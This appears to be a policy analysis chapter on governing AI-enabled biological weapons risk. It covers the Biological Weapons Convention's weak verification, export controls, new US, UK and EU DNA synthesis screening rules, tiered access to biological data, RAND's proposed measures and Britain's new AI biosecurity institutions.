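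RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* argues that the Convention predates current AI and is poorly suited to the problems AI raises. This criticism is fair when applied to the Convention's institutions but weaker when applied to its purpose-based definition. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the Convention lacks a permanent body to assess new science, a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and a way to verify that members comply.

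### A treaty without inspectors

The lack of verification has made the Convention easier to violate. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and then secretly expanded the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed up to 65,000 people.

In the 1990s member states tried to add inspections. After 24 negotiating sessions they had a 210-page draft that would have created an international organisation to visit declared sites and investigate suspicious ones. The United States rejected it in July 2001, saying that it would not improve compliance and would harm American security and commercial interests. The first objection has some merit, because much of the equipment has both peaceful and military uses, so an inspector would have to judge intent.

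Members now rely mainly on yearly declarations about their laboratories, defence research, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. Only slightly more than half of members submit one. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

A working group has spent four years on proposals to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Its final scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that by the end of the previous session, in August, delegates had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but still disagreed about transfer controls. Some states wanted easier access to biological materials, technology and expertise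 for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep their right to block transfers that could contribute to weapons.

According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, the group is also discussing how to strengthen verification. Guterres urged it to agree on a report by consensus so that the Convention's review conference can adopt the recommendations in 2027. Any member can block consensus, so the science mechanism is much more likely to be agreed than inspections are. That mechanism could give members earlier warning of advances in AI, but it could not reveal a hidden weapons programme.

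### Resolution 1540 and export controls

The Convention binds states, so a terrorist cannot violate it. Members have to pass their own laws against private weapons work, as the United States did in 1989.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) extends this duty to every UN member, including the eight countries that have not joined the Convention. Each member must outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make, acquire or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and their means of delivery, and must secure related materials and control their export. The resolution defines means of delivery to include "unmanned systems" specially designed for such use, so it can cover an autonomous vehicle. A committee reviews what states report about their laws, but it doesn't inspect laboratories or impose sanctions. Enforcement therefore depends on each country's police, customs officers and courts.

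Under export controls, a company needs a licence to sell certain biological materials, equipment and related technology abroad. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments, coordinates its members' control lists so that a buyer refused in one country can't order from another. Separate arrangements cover missiles and some uncrewed aircraft. Many countries also have "catch-all" rules, which apply the Convention's test of purpose to individual sales by requiring a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows or suspects that the buyer wants it for a weapon.

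Export controls suit physical goods better than software. They generally exempt published information, so they do little about a biological design tool that anyone can already download. They can still delay a state that needs foreign equipment. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* that researchers have done a lot to evaluate the risk of AI-enabled biological threats but much less to develop practical steps for reducing it. Better enforcement of existing export controls would be one such step, and quicker than a new treaty because the legal powers already exist.

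### How synthesis screening works

An AI-designed gene exists only as a computer file until somebody makes it. Most researchers order DNA or RNA from a manufacturer, though some print it in their own laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser. Synthesis screening adds a check at this step, which the Federation of American Scientists calls the "digital-physical boundary".

Screening has two parts. Software compares the ordered sequence with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the supplier checks who the customer is. If the software flags a vaccine researcher's order, for example, the supplier confirms that the researcher works at a real institute on a suitable project, and then fills the order. If a buyer with no institution and no explanation placed the same order, the supplier should refuse it and report it.

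Nucleic acid screening began voluntarily in the mid-2000s, when private groups wrote screening software for gene synthesis companies (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for checks that their competitors can skip. This helps explain why, in June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in a letter calling for mandatory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes the letter.

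The AI companies also had an interest in the outcome, since screening puts part of the burden of preventing misuse on another industry. But a check on DNA orders is useful even when a model's safeguards fail.

### American, British and European rules

In 2024 the US government made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. But suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with one that requires outside verification. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

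Under the new policy, scientists with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers, from approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains researchers, describes how the policy divides the work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets standards and verifies the organisations that screen orders, and the Department of Health and Human Services publishes the list of approved suppliers. Suppliers verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

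The policy also requires new benchtop synthesisers to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will test screeners and suppliers by posing as an attacker, which should give much better evidence than a supplier's own assurance. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to check what their staff buy.

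The policy's main legal limit is that it depends on federal money. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. A law would also be harder than the policy for a future president to withdraw. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

| | UK | US policy | US bills | EU |
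|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Guidance from October 2024 | In force in stages until October 2027 | Not passed | European Commission proposal |
| Binding? | No | Yes, for federally funded life scientists | Would be | Would be, if adopted |
| Outside tests of screening | Not required | NIST | NIST, under NTI's recommended version | Depends on the final law |

The UK guidance recommends that suppliers screen both customers and orders. The British government says it may make this mandatory, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to a January briefing by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). That proposal is separate from the AI Act and would apply whether or not AI designed the sequence.

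Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may lead foreign companies to adopt screening, without waiting for a treaty, to keep access to the American market. This is plausible for large exporters but less so for companies that sell only at home.

Experts broadly welcomed the November policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, gives the views of three of them. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to make misuse harder and hopes it will push companies to screen all their customers, which would hinder skilled people acting alone. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST has the money to do so much work so quickly. NIST's duties depend on available funding, so a budget cut could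 weaken the policy without a repeal.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. This is sensible even if screening works very well, because screening does nothing about natural epidemics.

Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, has set measurable goals for 2030. According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026), it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to correctly identify worrying sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would screen and identify these sequences correctly (0.8 × 0.9). The goals also include keeping DNA cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers, and not disclosing which suppliers are weakest. Regulators will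 have to balance that secrecy against the public's interest in knowing whether screening works. They could publish overall pass rates and give each supplier its own results in confidence.

### Customer checks at remote and automated laboratories

A remote laboratory sells finished experiments rather than DNA, and its customers may never handle the material or meet the staff. Neither NTI nor CITI Program mentions customer checks for such laboratories in its account of the US policy. A laboratory with federal life sciences funding would have to follow the purchasing rules, but those rules concern what it buys rather than whom it works for, which is the larger concern.

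The rules for DNA suppliers are a good starting point for laboratories that run experiments for customers. A laboratory could verify a new customer's identity and institution, ask about the purpose of the work, keep records and report serious concerns. It would also need to review the whole experiment, because a procedure can be dangerous even if the materials are harmless.

If a small company with no laboratory has an AI agent order 200 protein tests from a remote laboratory, the laboratory should know which company the agent represents and which employee authorised the order. It could then approve the 200 tests as one project and require new approval if the agent proposed something different. Without a named employee, neither the laboratory nor the police would know whom to ask about a suspicious request.

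The rule for benchtop synthesisers could also be adapted for automated laboratories, so that their control software would not start a job until an independent screener had authorised it. This would probably be more reliable than asking busy staff to remember a check, but it would first require standards for experiments. Those would be much harder to write than standards for DNA, because the purpose of an experiment is harder to compare with a list than a sequence is.

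Existing research rules may help, including the US government's July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, summarised its principles in an article quoted in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). He wrote that some research is too dangerous to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders are accountable for reporting them. Accountability is harder to assign in remote work, where one organisation designs the experiment and another carries it out. A contract could make both responsible for reviewing the risks, so that neither assumes the other has done so.

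### Access to biological tools and data

Governments and research institutions could also limit access to the most sensitive biological tools and data. The Federation of American Scientists lists "risk-tiered managed access", combined with monitoring for unusual behaviour, among its policy options. Most data might stay open. A second tier might require a verified identity, and a third might require approval of the scientist's institution and project.

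RAND's Steph Guerra, who led the August 2026 report, told Axios that drug companies already restrict many of their tools and datasets for commercial reasons. She is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities and research institutes. Academic scientists have good reasons to publish, since other researchers can then check and build on their work, so complying with a voluntary policy would go against their professional incentives.

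The number of tools to control may be manageable, since the index cited by Chan and colleagues rated fewer than a quarter of the leading biological tools it examined as having high potential for misuse. But most of these high-risk tools were already fully open source, so new rules would come too late to control the copies in circulation.

Another weakness of restricting code is that AI agents may be able to rebuild a tool without it. In the ReproBAIT study, they rebuilt a simple unreleased tool from its description and training data. Sensitive data may be easier to protect. An institution could let approved scientists analyse the data on its own computers without downloading them, much as some health agencies handle patient records. This would allow their research but make it much harder for anyone to train a copy of the tool elsewhere.

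### RAND's nine measures

RAND's August report proposes nine measures against a large AI-enabled biological attack. Axios groups them under four aims: managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring attacks. The table pairs each aim with controls that serve it and compares their likely effect on a lone actor and on a state.

| Aim | Examples | Lone actor | State |
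|---|---|---|---|
| Manage access to information | Model safeguards, tiered access to data | Strong, if no open alternative exists | Weak, since a state can produce its own data and tools |
| Disrupt access to materials | Synthesis screening, export controls | Strong, because the person usually has to buy from others | Limited to delay |
| Detect misuse | Reports of suspicious orders, account monitoring | Useful | Depends more on intelligence services |
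| Deter attacks | Vaccines, disease surveillance, threat of retaliation | Uncertain | **The main protection** |

States need separate treatment because they can make their own DNA, license their own laboratories and exempt their scientists from the rules. A government planning an attack might still hold back if it expected other countries to identify it and retaliate, or expected the attack to fail. RAND therefore counts public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. Good vaccines and early detection make a biological weapon less useful and save lives if deterrence fails.

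Detection systems can deter attacks only if officials act on their alarms. BioWatch, an American programme meant to detect biological attacks on cities, often raised false alarms because of naturally occurring microbes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, these alarms undermined trust in the system.

Guerra thinks AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds and wants several layers of protection that reinforce one another. In Righetti's first scenario, AI makes an epidemic caused by a lone attacker seven times as likely. New controls would then have to stop about six in every seven otherwise successful attacks to bring the risk back to where it started. A single control would rarely be that effective, but two independent controls that each stopped 62% of attacks would be enough, since only about 14% would get past both (0.38 × 0.38).

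That calculation doesn't apply to states, or to controls that share a weakness, such as two checks that rely on the same identity document.

### The cost to medical research

The main objection to these controls is that they could slow research that protects people from disease. Vaccine developers may most need the same data that is most useful for making a pathogen more dangerous. Delays would most affect small institutions and scientists in poorer countries, who have fewer staff to complete applications and may be unknown to the people who approve them. The dispute in Geneva over transfers is partly about the same problem, because the Biological Weapons Convention also protects the exchange of materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

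The objection is much stronger against some controls than others. Synthesis screening creates little work for a regular customer once the supplier has verified them, and most orders should pass automatically. Somebody still has to do the administrative work, and Esvelt expects the new American policy to add greatly to biosafety officers' workload. Restrictions on data could hinder research far more, because a scientist who can't see a dataset may never learn what it would have made possible.

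Guerra proposes combining tiers of access with large projects that produce more biological data for medicine. Whether this works depends on how quickly scientists get approval. A two-day wait will harm few projects, but a doctoral student who has to wait six months may have to choose another topic. A government that introduces tiers should therefore publish waiting times and rejection rates, and let rejected applicants appeal.

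*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, similarly recommends that regulators keep evaluating how their rules affect innovation and use incentives for safety where they can. On the available evidence, the case for universal synthesis screening is considerably stronger than that for restricting access to large amounts of biological data. Screening applies only when somebody tries to obtain genetic material, while data restrictions affect everyone who might want to learn from the data.

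### Britain's two new institutions

Britain is also investing in defences that don't restrict research. On 24 October 2026 the government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit organisation that will use advanced AI to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The government is backing the lab with up to £300 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

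Only £100 million of that is government money. OpenAI will provide another £100 million in computing and credits for using its models, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Up to two thirds of the total is therefore in kind, and the lab can't spend it on salaries or laboratory equipment. The value of the credits depends on the prices the companies set.

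The contributions could still be very useful, since both companies also promise trusted access to models for biological work. But they could create a conflict of interest if the government asks the lab to judge whether its sponsors' models are safe. The lab's announced mission is to develop defences, and the UK AI Security Institute already tests models, so keeping the two jobs separate should be fairly easy.

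MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, launched an AI Threat Assessment Centre in 2026, according to EconoTimes. The centre deals with threats from particular people and groups. It draws on the UK AI Security Institute and other agencies, so it can combine technical test results with intelligence about who might want to cause harm. AI companies and DNA suppliers usually lack that intelligence. In October MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, but said the outcome he feared had not yet happened.
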